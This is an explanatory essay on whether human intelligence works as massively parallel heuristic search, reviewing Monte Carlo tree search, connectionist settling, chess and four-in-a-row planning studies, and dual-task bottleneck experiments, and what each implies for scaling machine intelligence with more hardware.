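# Is Human Intelligence a Massively Parallel Heuristic Search, and What Would That Mean for Scaling Machine Intelligence?

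## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have disagreed since the 1950s about how humans think. One view is that the brain tries many possible answers at once, partly at random, and uses rules of thumb to keep the number manageable. Other views are that it works through a few possibilities one after another, recognises the answer from past experience, or lets a whole network of neurons settle on whatever fits best. The disagreement matters for machines because a computer with twice as many processors can try twice as many possibilities at once. If intelligence mostly consists of trying possibilities side by side, bigger computers are a fairly direct way to get more of it. Extra processors help much less if intelligence depends on long chains of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before.

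A short exchange on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, raised the question in nearly these terms in about 2012 or 2013, in the comments on a post titled *Why AI may not foom*. In the forum's slang, an AI "fooms" if it improves itself so quickly that it leaves human intelligence behind almost overnight. The post's author thought slower, smoother growth quite likely, and assumed that a program could split the search for its own improvements almost perfectly among many processors. A commenter objected that doubling the hardware does not usually double the performance. The author then asked for the commenter's view of human thought, and suggested that people might arrive at good approximate answers through "a massive parallel search".

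The commenter answered that nobody knows how the brain forms high-level thoughts, but guessed that it uses some sort of parallel Monte Carlo search, driven by complicated heuristics that are partly innate and partly learned. The same person added that a chicken brain running 10,000 times faster would still not be a superhuman intelligence. Someone else found a massive parallel search very unlikely, arguing that running one procedure a hundred times in parallel takes a hundred nearly identical pieces of hardware. The visual system has them, because many neurons detect lines and edges, each for its own part of the retina, and that is why people recognise images so fast. Thinking seemed to this commenter the exact opposite, since it is usually slow and people have to learn it. A further reply was that most of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has largely the same architecture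 as its visual part, and it cited as evidence that people who lose one area often recover, with another area filling in.

Both parties to that last disagreement said they were not experts, and they did not pursue it further. Much of the disagreement arose because they used the word "parallel" to mean two different things.

### Search, heuristics and random trials

A small anagram is enough to define most of the terms. The task is to rearrange the letters N, O, A, P, I into an English word. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 arrangements, and a solver could write them out and look each one up in a dictionary until one is a word. Finding a solution by generating candidates and testing them is called search. A candidate can be a complete answer or a single step, such as a choice of first letter. Whatever distinguishes correct candidates from wrong ones is called a verifier, and here it is the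 dictionary.

A heuristic is a fallible rule for choosing which candidates to try first, or for judging how good a half-finished one looks. Two heuristics for this puzzle are "start with a consonant" and "avoid three vowels in a row". Together they cut the 120 arrangements to 24, including PIANO. But the same rules can reject a correct answer, as they would if the letters spelled ADIEU.

Monte Carlo search draws some of its candidates at random and judges by the results. Suppose the solver wonders whether the word begins with P. She puts P first, shuffles the other four letters behind it, and scores the result by how many of its four neighbouring pairs are common in English. She does this ten times with P first and ten times with O first, then compares the averages. Each random completion is a rollout, which is one simulated continuation from the current state. In a board game, a rollout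 is a quick simulation of the rest of the game, scored by who wins. A single rollout is weak evidence, but the average of many gives a usable estimate of how good the shared first choice was, without examining every continuation.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a more economical version, best known from programs that play the board game Go. The program keeps a tree of choices. For the anagram, the first fork has five branches, one for each possible first letter; each of those leads to a fork with four branches for the second letter, and so on. For every branch the program records how many trials have gone through it and how well they scored. It then repeats four steps:

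1. Selection: starting from the first fork, walk down the recorded tree, at each fork taking the branch with the best combination of a high average and few trials so far.
2. Expansion: at the edge of the recorded tree, add a new branch, say "P, then I".
3. Simulation: fill in the rest at random and score the result (a rollout).
4. Backup, which many texts call backpropagation: add the score to the record of every branch on the path just taken.

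A common rule for the selection step gives each branch the value *average* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*), where *N* is the number of trials that have passed through the fork, *n* is the number that took this branch, and *c* is a constant that sets how strongly the rule favors less-tried branches. Suppose that after 20 trials branch P has had eight, with an average score of 0.6, and branch I has had three, with an average of 0.5. With *c* = 1 their values are about 1.21 and 1.50, so the next trial goes to I despite its lower average, because it has been tried less. As trials accumulate, the bonus shrinks and they concentrate on the branches that have done well. The procedure is partly serial, because each selection depends on the results of earlier trials. A program that launches a thousand rollouts at once has to choose where to send each one without the results of the others.

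### Parallel hardware, parallel search and serial depth

If 120 people in a room each hold a card with a different arrangement of the five letters and check it against a dictionary, they are doing a parallel search, which means evaluating many separate candidates at the same time. If they instead share one card so large that each person can see only a small patch of it, they have to pool what they see to read the arrangement written there. They all still work at once, but they are examining only one candidate. The room is still parallel hardware, which means only that many processing units work at the same time, whatever they compute.

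A brain could be like the room with the single card. The LessWrong reply about the uniform architecture of the cortex concerns hardware, so even if it is entirely right, we can't tell from it how many candidates the brain considers at once. A parallel procedure can also be simulated on serial hardware. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) described software for simulating networks in which all the units are active together. The program simulated each unit and link with a separate function call, which made it slow, but it allowed researchers to study a parallel process on an ordinary computer.

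We also need to distinguish breadth, the amount of work done at one moment, from serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. The 120 card-holders have great breadth and almost no serial depth. Adding two 64-digit numbers by the school method has a serial depth of 64, since each column needs the carry from the column before. But a different method can sometimes do the same task with less serial depth. Engineers have long built adding circuits that work out the carries in advance, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits. People doing a task step by step is therefore weak evidence that it can only be done that way.

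With this in hand, the objection that thinking is too slow to be parallel loses much of its force. Slowness is what one would expect from a process of great serial depth, and each of its steps could still occupy billions of neurons. Recognising a face is the opposite case, with enormous breadth and few steps. (Planning depth is something else again: it is how many moves ahead a person or program looks. A chess player who looks three moves ahead may need hundreds of serial steps to do it.)

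Developers face the same choice between breadth and depth when they decide how a language model should use test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. They can use it for depth, by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning in which each step builds on the text so far, or for breadth, by parallel sampling. Parallel sampling means drawing many independent answers from one model and then choosing or combining them, ideally with the help of a verifier.

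### Four accounts of thought

The oldest of the four accounts is serial heuristic search. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, published its classic statement in 1976. They said that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible ones, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test. In chess the test is easy, since any player can recognize checkmate, but no one has a generator that produces only winning moves. Players have to generate alternatives and judge them by rough and often mistaken measures, and on this account intelligence is choosing well what to try next. Part of the evidence came from transcripts of people talking aloud while they solved problems. Newell and Simon took many of the mechanisms of their General Problem Solver, an early program, from close study of these transcripts.

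They called the process serial for a practical reason. A system that can do only a little processing in a short time may as well be treated as doing one thing at a time, and they expressly set aside imaginary machines that could explore every branch of an exponentially growing tree at once. This claim is weaker than it sounds. A brain that weighed five candidates at once would not be strictly serial, but five is a tiny fraction of a tree with millions of branches, so the solver's success would still depend on which candidates it chose to try.

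The LessWrong commenter's guess was parallel Monte Carlo search, which considers many candidates at once, draws them at random, and uses heuristics to steer the draws. A search can have some of these features without the others. Another participant in the thread pointed to a 2012 paper by Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman that connects Monte Carlo methods with human cognitive biases. The paper uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each random draw starts from the previous one, so evidence that the mind uses this method would support randomness and, if anything, count against parallelism.

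The brain is also too small to give every candidate in a large search its own neurons. Feldman and colleagues pointed out that the eye has more than a million output cells, so a visual procedure that needed a separate unit for every pair of them would need about 10¹² units, while the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. Similarly, fourteen different letters have about 87 billion arrangements, close to one for every neuron in the brain. A parallel search in the brain would therefore have to sample only a tiny fraction of the candidates or depend heavily on good heuristics, and the commenter's version allows for both.

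Recognition means producing a good answer directly from learned patterns, with little or no search. A practised Scrabble player who sees N, O, A, P, I does not run through the 120 possible arrangements, but sees PIANO at once. In the study of expertise, the idea goes back to work on chess players in the 1970s by William Chase and, again, Herbert Simon, who evidently saw no conflict between recognition and search. The computer scientist Scott Fahlman has argued for a related view of everyday thought, in which people recognise things and draw simple inferences with no noticeable delay or effort, though these tasks are computationally very demanding and neurons are slow. He suggests that people do this by avoiding the intractable forms of the problems and using massively parallel processing, perhaps of a very simple kind. He worked out some of this in the mid-1970s while designing NETL, a knowledge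 system for parallel hardware. Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, a blog post on human-equivalent processing power, also describes the brain's activity as vastly parallel pattern-matching, and takes this as a good reason to expect parallel hardware to suit artificial intelligence.

The last account is parallel settling, in which many units adjust to one another until the network represents one consistent answer. Connectionists championed this account in the 1980s, modelling the mind with networks of simple connected units. In *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, Thomas and McClelland (2025) trace the approach to the observation that large, densely connected networks of this kind can solve some complex tasks in a modest number of sequential steps.

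Feldman and colleagues used the Necker cube to explain how settling works. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that people see alternately with one corner in front and then another. Their network for it has 26 units and 138 links. Some units represent the orientation of a corner, some represent which of two corners is nearer, and two represent the whole cube seen one way or the other. Units that belong to the same interpretation excite each other, and every unit has a rival that it inhibits. Each unit repeatedly adds up its positive and negative inputs and adjusts its own activity, on a scale from −100 to 100. After a period of competition, all the units of one interpretation are at the maximum and all their rivals are at the minimum. This matches viewers' reports that the whole cube flips at once rather than one corner at a time.

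The same mechanism can handle ambiguous words. In "Bob threw a ball for charity", the "sphere" sense of "ball" is stronger at first because it is more common. The word "charity" then strengthens the "dance" sense, which weakens the "sphere" sense. This in turn weakens the reading of "threw" as "propelled", until a different coalition of meanings is strongest.

A network like this might in principle go on changing forever. *Energy and the Behavior of Connectionist Models* (Feldman, 1985) discusses a way to prove things about its behaviour by defining a counterpart to energy in physics. For units with activities *aᵢ* and symmetric links of strength *wᵢⱼ*, the textbook form is *E* = −½ Σ *wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ*. Two units with a positive link lower *E* when they agree. If every adjustment lowers *E* or leaves it unchanged, a network with a finite number of states has to come to rest at a point where no single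 change would improve the fit, though this may not be the best fit overall. The method covers only a restricted class of networks.

Some researchers also count settling as search, because the network moves through a space of possible states. Learning, perception and evolution are all search in that wide sense, so the answer to the LessWrong question is trivially yes. Settling is not parallel search under the narrower definition used here, because the network has a single changing state rather than a set of separate candidates, each with its own score.

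### The hundred-step argument

The connectionists' best-known argument came from Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard in 1982. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds for its basic operation. At five milliseconds each, about a hundred consecutive steps fit in half a second, whereas the best programs of the 1980s took millions of steps on the same tasks and were less general. Feldman and his colleagues added that neurons are noisy and can pass only a few bits to one another in the time available, so the brain cannot send complicated structures as messages and must store its knowledge in the connections. This limit is also a problem for a parallel search if it would have to send whole candidates to a central evaluator.

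The argument is sound within its scope. Even if we generously allow one millisecond per step, the limit only rises to 500 steps, so whatever the brain does in half a second must involve many operations in parallel and few in sequence.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, two critics of connectionism, held that thought needs structured symbols, a "language of thought". In a passage of *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that Chater and Oaksford quote, they replied that the speed argument rules out only an absurd hypothesis about how the brain implements its cognitive architecture. A step in a psychological theory need not be a step of one neuron, just as printing a document is one step if we count clicks and many thousands if we count letters. A serial theory in which a person names a picture in ten mental operations of 50 milliseconds each therefore stays well within the limit, provided that many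 neurons share the work of each operation. The reply works, but anyone who gives it accepts that a broad and shallow process carries out each operation, and still has to explain what that process is.

The argument also covers only quick acts. The LessWrong commenters were arguing about slow, deliberate thought, and a chess player who thinks for ten minutes has time for about 120,000 neural steps in a row, which is plenty for a long serial search. The argument doesn't help us choose among the accounts that involve parallel processing either, because recognition, settling, and a parallel search that quickly tests all its candidates at once all fit into a hundred steps.

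### What each account predicts

Telling the accounts apart requires looking at finer details of behaviour, at neural activity, and at what happens when a system gets more hardware.

| If thought is mainly | People should | Neural activity should | More hardware should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial heuristic search | take longer the more candidates they try, and be able to report their steps in order | represent one candidate after another | help little, unless it makes each step faster or better chosen |
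| Parallel Monte Carlo search | give answers that vary by chance from one attempt to the next, and weigh extra candidates at little cost in time | represent several separate candidates at the same moment | allow more candidates at once, with gains that depend on how fast the possibilities multiply |
| Recognition | give good answers almost at once in familiar situations and do much worse in unfamiliar ones | run from perception to answer without passing through alternatives | help by storing more patterns, and add little at the moment of answering |
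| Parallel settling | arrive at one whole interpretation, switch abruptly between rivals, and lean towards whichever one the context favours | begin as a mixture and converge on one stable pattern | let a larger network satisfy more constraints in about the same time |

The connectionists were optimistic about hardware. In *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Geoffrey Hinton, a leading connectionist, gave two reasons for studying connectionist networks. They resemble the brain more closely than conventional computers do, and because they are massively parallel, any computation they perform efficiently can make good use of parallel hardware. This supports building larger networks, but not running a thousand copies of the same network side by side, which is how a believer in parallel search would want to spend the money.

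Some of the predictions are hard to tell apart in practice. Early in settling, two rival readings are both partly active, so a recording from that moment could look like a parallel search with two candidates. Rapid alternation between two candidates could look the same if the instrument is too slow to detect the switching. The accounts can also be combined. A chess player might recognise three plausible moves, follow them up one at a time, and judge each resulting position by a settling process that takes a fifth of a second. A finding can therefore support both recognition as the source of the candidates and serial search as the way of comparing them.

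## How far ahead and how widely people search

The oldest detailed evidence on how people combine recognition with search comes from chess players who thought aloud. Adriaan de Groot, a psychologist and one of the strongest players in the Netherlands, began studying them in 1938, during a tournament for the world's best players. The work became his doctoral thesis in 1946, according to KWABC's short biography, *Adrianus Dingeman de Groot*. He showed players an unfamiliar position and recorded what they said as they chose a move.

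### What people report while they think

De Groot's grandmasters mentioned hardly any more moves than weaker players and followed them hardly any further, which suggests that strong players don't win by searching more. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports that depth and width of search were about the same at every level, while differences in how well players understood a position were already plain after five seconds. Researchers who built on this work estimated that a typical search covers fewer than a hundred positions. With about 35 legal moves at each turn, a complete search only three moves deep would cover more than 40,000 positions.

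De Groot's sample was small, and later researchers have criticised his statistics and choice of participants, as *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* notes. The main result has held up fairly well. The psychologist Fernand Gobet repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players, who had up to 30 minutes per position. According to *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*, an article on Chess.com, the stronger players did not examine more positions. They searched deeper on average, but their deepest lines were no deeper than the weaker players'. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) found that grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players, but otherwise supported de Groot's findings.

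The numbers depend a good deal on the positions, though. Classical estimates for top players, collected by Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, put the average depth between 3.6 and 5.4 moves and the maximum between 6.8 and 9.1. They also cite a study in which grandmasters averaged 13.8. When Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet used very complex positions, they found that skill strongly affected both depth and the number of positions examined, and some of their counts were ten times as high as earlier ones. Perhaps de Groot's grandmasters searched so little because they did not need to search more.

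Newell and Simon used the same method on puzzles. In DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver knows only that D is 5. The other nine letters allow 362,880 assignments. But D + D makes 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries to the next column. That column is L + L + 1, so R is odd. The leftmost column is D + G, so R is also greater than 5 and must be 7 or 9. People's transcripts read much like this. They make one inference or trial assignment at a time and go back to an earlier point when they reach a contradiction. They need at most a few hundred steps because each inference rules out thousands of assignments.

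Chase and Simon explained in 1973 how such a small search could be enough in chess. They showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master replaced about 16 of some 25 pieces, a good amateur about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have memorised many familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", and that recognising a chunk brings plausible moves to mind, so masters need to search only those. The study tested just three people, and the master was out of practice. Later experiments confirmed that masters have a large advantage on real positions, but found that they also have a small one on random positions.

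Spoken reports leave out a good deal. De Groot's players spent an average of 3.1 minutes getting their bearings before they proposed any moves, and Gobet's spent 2.3, according to *Intuition in chess*. The players may have narrowed the choice to a few candidates during those minutes. Speech is also slow and serial. A player who mentions a new position every five seconds can report only 180 in a quarter of an hour. A low count therefore measures how many positions the player considered consciously, but it is almost no evidence of how many a fast unconscious process might have examined.

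### A search model fitted to people's moves

Researchers can also infer how people search from the moves they make. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, did this for a game that is simple to simulate but far too large to search exhaustively. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions.

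Their model starts from a quick estimate of how good a position is for one player, Black. In slightly simplified notation,

*V* = *w*₀*D* + Σ *wᵢ*(*c*₁*nᵢ* − *c*₂*mᵢ*) + noise.

*D* is how much closer Black's pieces are to the centre than White's. *nᵢ* and *mᵢ* are how many times each player has a useful pattern, such as three pieces in a line with the fourth square empty, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that pattern. *c*₁ and *c*₂ adjust for whose turn it is, since three in a line is worth more to the player about to move. The noise is a random error drawn separately for each position.

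Before looking ahead, the model randomly selects some of the patterns to ignore for the rest of the decision. This represents lapses of attention, and ignoring the wrong pattern can make the model miss an immediate win.

The model then builds a tree of continuations by best-first search, always extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. In one illustration, Black has two candidate moves, with values of 2.3 and 1.8. The model extends the first and considers three replies by White, the most damaging of which leaves a position worth 0.3. White would presumably choose that reply, so the value of Black's first move drops to 0.3 and the model turns to the second. At every extension it also prunes, discarding moves that look worse than the best one by more than a set threshold. A 2012 experiment by Quentin Huys and colleagues provides independent evidence for pruning, since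 people tended to abandon any line that began with a large loss, even when later gains would have made up for it.

After each extension, the search has a fixed chance of stopping. When it stops, the model plays the move with the highest value. Where the search extends next depends on earlier results, so the algorithm as written is serial.

Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of 40 people and tested it on held-out moves. It predicted the exact square the person chose 40.8% of the time, compared with a few per cent for a random choice among the empty squares. People who knew the game could tell the model's play from human play with only 55.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The team also tried 22 alternative models, including a form of Monte Carlo tree search, and found that a good fit needed pattern-based values, a search tree and some way of overlooking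 things.

The model did less well on evidence about the process of thinking. Its predicted response times correlated with people's actual ones at 0.35 on average, accounting for about 12% of the variation. For eye movements, the correlation between the squares the model searched and the squares people looked at was 0.54, or about 29%. These are respectable results for a model fitted only to choices, but they leave most of the variation unexplained, so people could be using a different process.

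The model fit most people best with a planning depth of 4 to 6, counting both players' moves. A depth of five means three moves of one's own and two replies. The later moves are only loosely planned, because the model's errors add up along each line. Players reported looking less far ahead than the model estimated. Part of the gap may come from the model's random stopping rule, which often lets the search continue after it has stopped affecting the model's choice. The estimated depth fell when the team added a rule that stops the search once the decision is unlikely to change.

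The changes with practice are easier to trust than the absolute depths. Thirty people played over five sessions and gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. That is enough for an expected score of about 63% against their former selves. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 points of the gain and fewer oversights for 46, while slightly worse pattern weights took away 6.6. These add up to about 75 points, so the three measures don't explain the whole improvement. Players also moved faster in later sessions, so they weren't planning deeper simply by taking longer. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, depth also rose and oversights fell, but the pattern weights, which started out worse, improved.

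Another experiment limited players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. If fitted depth measures how much people compute, it should rise with the time available. It did, by about 0.6 of a move between the shortest and longest limits, but the players did not get any stronger. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that people overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of searching deeper. That is possible, but the estimate of oversights comes from the same fitted model, and it is odd that people would pay less attention when they are less rushed. At the least, searching somewhat deeper helped players little here when they could not reliably see what was on the board.

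### Playing a game for the first time

People in those experiments played the same game repeatedly. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied what people do before they have any experience with a game. They made up 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants, by changing the board, the number of pieces needed in a row, or the rules. In one variant, the first player to make three in a row loses. More than 1,000 people took part across several studies.

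In the first of these, 238 people read the rules of a game and estimated the chances of a first-player win and of a draw. Collins and colleagues modelled their judgements with a model they call the Intuitive Gamer. It looks one move ahead and scores each move by how long a line it makes, how long an opposing line it blocks, and how near it is to the centre. It then picks a move at random, favouring those with higher scores. To judge a game, the model plays a handful of complete games against itself in this way and counts the results. These games are rollouts, so the model is a small Monte Carlo search guided by heuristics.

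| Model | How it chooses moves | Share of variation in people's judgements explained |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | One move of look-ahead, with better moves more likely | 81% |
| Expert Gamer | Search about five moves deep | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 10,000 expansions of the tree | 60% |
| Intuitive Gamer without randomness | One move of look-ahead, always taking the top-scoring move | 53% |
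| Random player | Any legal move, all equally likely | 47% |

The 81% is about as high as any model could score, because the average judgements of half the participants explained only 82% of the variation in the other half's. Collins and colleagues estimated the number of imagined games from how much people disagreed. People who imagine only one game each will give extreme answers and so disagree more, while people who imagine hundreds will nearly all agree. The actual spread matched about five to seven games per person, or perhaps four if people stop imagining some games early.

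This supports part of the LessWrong commenter's guess that people think by Monte Carlo search with heuristics, though whether human guesses in general behave like random samples is a larger question. It doesn't support the idea that the search is massive. Six games of fifteen moves come to 90 imagined moves, and participants had to spend at least a minute on each game, so they could have imagined the moves one after another, three every two seconds. They could also try moves out on an on-screen board, so some of the simulation may not have happened in their heads.

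The same shallow player also predicted how people played. In 1,808 first-time matches between 302 people, the probability it gave to the moves people made was about 1.7 times the Expert Gamer's, on geometric average. It was the largest component of the best-fitting mixture of models in 37 of 41 games. The exceptions included noughts and crosses, which people already knew, and some games with unusual rules. Towards the end of a game, when fewer moves remained, deeper versions of the model fitted about as well as the shallow one.

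These results conflict with the earlier ones. Van Opheusden and colleagues' players already had a fitted depth of about five in their first session, whereas Collins and colleagues' players look as if they think one move ahead. Experience may explain some of the difference, since even a first session consisted of many games. But the Expert Gamer also differs somewhat from the model that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted. It always expands its tree 636 times, and Collins and colleagues did not adjust its depth to individual players, so it may have matched people less well partly because it plays too well. Monte Carlo tree search did poorly for a similar reason, since 10,000 expansions make it a nearly perfect player of these games, unlike people who have just read the rules. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that a Monte Carlo tree search with a very small budget and good heuristics would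 look much like the Intuitive Gamer.

### When people plan more and when they plan less

How far ahead a person searches may not be fixed. Eluchans and colleagues gave people 90 puzzles on a phone, each a grid of paths with up to eight gems to collect without passing through the same point twice. In some puzzles, always going to the nearest gem works. In others it leads to a dead end, and the solver has to think several gems ahead. The researchers built eight versions of a simple planner, which look from one to eight gems ahead, and compared them with the routes of 65 people up to the first time each person turned back. For each group of puzzles, the version that most often fitted best was the one that looked only as far ahead as the puzzles required.

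People therefore seem to plan about as far as a problem requires, though it is less clear how they know how far that is. They might judge the difficulty at a glance, or try a shallow plan first and deepen it when it fails. Eluchans and colleagues acknowledge that people may not plan the way their planner does. One of their checks also weakens the conclusion. When they let the planners make occasional random moves, the fit improved, but they could no longer distinguish adaptive planning from planning that always looks eight gems ahead. A person who always planned deeply but made more slips on hard puzzles might look much the same as one who planned adaptively.

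People also plan less when planning is less useful. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) had 300 people choose paths down a branching tree of treasure chests, each labelled with a number of points. For one group, some labels were false. For another, the numbers further down could change before the player reached them. For a third, the game sometimes reversed the player's choice of left or right. In all three groups, people spent less time on their first choice as the randomness increased. Chess players seem to ration their time similarly. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* found that they think longer when further calculation is worth more.

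In the models that best fit the choices of Lei and colleagues' participants, search depth stayed the same, but people became less sensitive to differences in value between paths. They also planned as if nothing random would happen, adding up the numbers on the chests as though all of them were reliable. This is evidence against one kind of Monte Carlo search, in which a planner simulates the chance events at random and averages the results. Such a planner would ignore the numbers once they were all meaningless, as would one that calculated expected values exactly, but Lei and colleagues report that people still responded to them. The experiment can't rule out that individuals mixed strategies. Because each choice had only two options, it also provides little evidence about how people sample when there are many.

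### Recognition and search in experts

Gobet has been the most persistent defender of the view that experts owe their skill mainly to recognition. In a 1996 paper, *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, he and Simon studied a top grandmaster who played about half a dozen other grandmasters at once. He had much less time to look ahead than in a tournament, yet his results corresponded to a rating only slightly below his usual one. If his strength had depended on long calculation, his results should have been worse.

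Dennis Holding, a psychologist who thought that search mattered more, attacked the chunking theory on several grounds. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, accepted two of his criticisms, that the theory had underestimated the size of the chunks and how much players store in long-term memory, but held that a modest extension of the theory dealt with both. The extension adds "templates", larger patterns with open slots that players can fill quickly. According to *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, templates help players search by letting them store new information fast, go from one familiar type of position to another instead of move by move, and make up for details that fade from the imagined board.

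So the recognition theory always allowed for search. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst reported in 2003 that grandmasters make more and larger mistakes in fast games than in slow ones, and took this as evidence that calculation matters a great deal. Gobet replied in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that nobody disputes the need to combine recognition and search. *Intuition in chess* notes that in complex positions, players of all levels tend to improve on their first idea when they have five minutes to think, although stronger players already have better first ideas.

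The four-in-a-row experiments have reopened the debate, and Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, accept that players of that game search deeper as they improve. Van Opheusden and colleagues asked experienced players and newcomers to rebuild positions from memory, much as Chase and Simon had. In one position, the experienced players correctly restored a line of three pieces 84% of the time, and the newcomers 42%. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that people who take in the relevant patterns more quickly and accurately can evaluate more positions per second, and so look further ahead in the same time. If so, better recognition causes deeper search, and there is little point in asking which of the two expertise consists of. Chess has many more patterns to learn than four-in-a-row, so recognition probably explains more of the difference between chess players.

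The argument that fast play depends on recognition assumes that search is slow, but this need only be true of search that players can describe. As with the hundred-step argument, speed alone can't distinguish recognition from parallel search. The experiments with scattered pieces are stronger evidence for recognition, since familiarity shouldn't matter to a player who relies on raw parallel search. But these experiments test memory, and a player could remember a position badly and still search it well.

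### Whether a good fit reveals the algorithm

If a search model predicts people's moves, it is tempting to conclude that people search in the same way. A second study of four-in-a-row shows why that is risky. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained neural networks on nearly 11 million games from the mobile app. The networks took in a board and gave a probability for each possible next move. They contained no search tree and no explicit simulation of future play. The largest one predicted 41.7% of people's moves correctly, against 34.9% for the search model on the same data. (The search model's earlier score of 40.8% came from different players, with separate settings for each.)

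Success in predicting people's moves is therefore poor evidence that they search a tree. This does not prove that people play without searching, because a network that has seen millions of moves can learn to imitate the results of a search without doing one. Kuperwajs and colleagues used the network to find where the search model went wrong, and saw that the search model tended to prune defensive moves that people noticed. Correcting this closed only about a tenth of the gap between the two models, so people must be doing a good deal that the search model does not capture.

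Better evidence comes from changes that should affect one part of the model and not another. The fitted depth rises with practice and with thinking time. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) found that it was lower in ten patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients also overlooked more patterns than the comparison groups. So the fitted depth must measure something real about how much people work out before moving, but it could be total effort rather than the length of an actual chain of imagined moves. Recordings of brain activity during planning can test this more directly.

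Choices are even less informative about whether a search is parallel. A program will choose the same move whether it examines ten positions one after another or all at once. The timing should differ, but the search model explains only about an eighth of the variation in people's response times. Eye movements don't show whether the search is parallel either, because the eyes can fixate only one place at a time even if the brain is considering several.

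Taken literally, the fitted model would require players to search extremely fast. Collins and colleagues calculate that van Opheusden and colleagues' players would expand the search tree an average of 636 times per move, and each expansion evaluates every legal move, often about twenty. Someone who moved after five seconds would have about eight milliseconds for each expansion, enough for one or two neural steps in a row. No conscious serial search could go that fast. But the figure is only weak evidence for massive unconscious search, because it depends heavily on the stopping rule, and van Opheusden and colleagues say that the stopping point cannot be determined from choices alone. A search with far fewer expansions could produce nearly the same moves.

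People's mistakes are more revealing. A parallel search that tested every next move would need only about twenty candidates in the middle of a four-in-a-row game, and it would never miss a move that wins at once. People do miss such moves, and van Opheusden and colleagues needed to include overlooked patterns in their model mainly to explain this. Their eye tracker recorded several of these misses, and in most of them the player had never looked at the winning square. A parallel search could still be at work among the squares a player notices, or it could use heuristics so poor that it discards winning moves. But if people can miss one of twenty candidates because they did not look at it, they are evidently not testing them all at once.

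## Whether people can think about several things at once

People who think aloud can describe only one step at a time, even if their brains are working on several, so we can't tell from their reports whether they think about several things at once. Psychologists test this more directly by asking people to make two decisions at almost the same moment and measuring how much the second is delayed.

### Two decisions at nearly the same time

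In a typical experiment, a tone sounds and the participant presses one of two buttons to show whether it was high or low. A fraction of a second after the tone, some digits appear on a screen, and she has to say the highest one aloud. Both tasks are easy, and they use different senses and different muscles, but the sooner the digits follow the tone, the longer she takes to respond to them. Telford, who apparently first demonstrated the effect in 1931, called it the psychological refractory period, after the short time a neuron needs to recover between signals. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviewed decades of such experiments and found delays of hundreds of milliseconds even between tasks with almost nothing in common. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* reports that the delay can reach half a second or more. A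 half-second delay would add about seven metres to the stopping distance of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour.

Pashler concluded that one stage of the process, choosing the response, can handle only one decision at a time. To see how this would produce the delay, suppose, using invented numbers, that perceiving a signal takes 100 milliseconds, choosing a response takes 200 and making the movement takes 100, for a total of 400. If both signals arrive together, the first decision occupies the choosing stage from 100 to 300 milliseconds and the second from 300 to 500, so the second response comes at 600 instead of 400. If the second signal arrives 100 milliseconds after the first, its response still comes at 600, which is 500 milliseconds after the signal. Each millisecond cut from the gap between the signals therefore adds a millisecond to the second response time, and measured delays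 often come close to this pattern.

We can't tell from the delay alone which stage causes it. To find out, Pashler compared the mind to a bank with a single teller. If the teller is busy with someone else, a customer can take longer to fill in her deposit slip without leaving any later, but talking to the teller for three extra minutes always keeps her there three minutes longer. Similarly, a dim second signal, which takes longer to perceive, should matter less when the person is still choosing the first response, while a harder second choice should add the same delay whatever the interval between the signals. Experiments confirmed both predictions. When McCann and Johnston shuffled the matching between shapes and keys, second responses slowed by about 60 milliseconds whether the signals came close together or far apart. In another experiment, pressing three keys instead of one for the first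 response took an extra 489 milliseconds but delayed the second response by only 64, so the movement lies mostly outside the bottleneck.

Some operations closer to thinking than pressing a button also have to queue. Retrieving a memorised word pair is one, and rotating a shape in the mind is apparently another. Pashler also mentions informal studies in which silently subtracting seven, over and over, interfered badly with choosing responses. Recognising familiar things doesn't have to queue in this way. People could tell whether a green T was present among green Os and red Ts almost as accurately while choosing a response to a tone as when they were doing nothing else.

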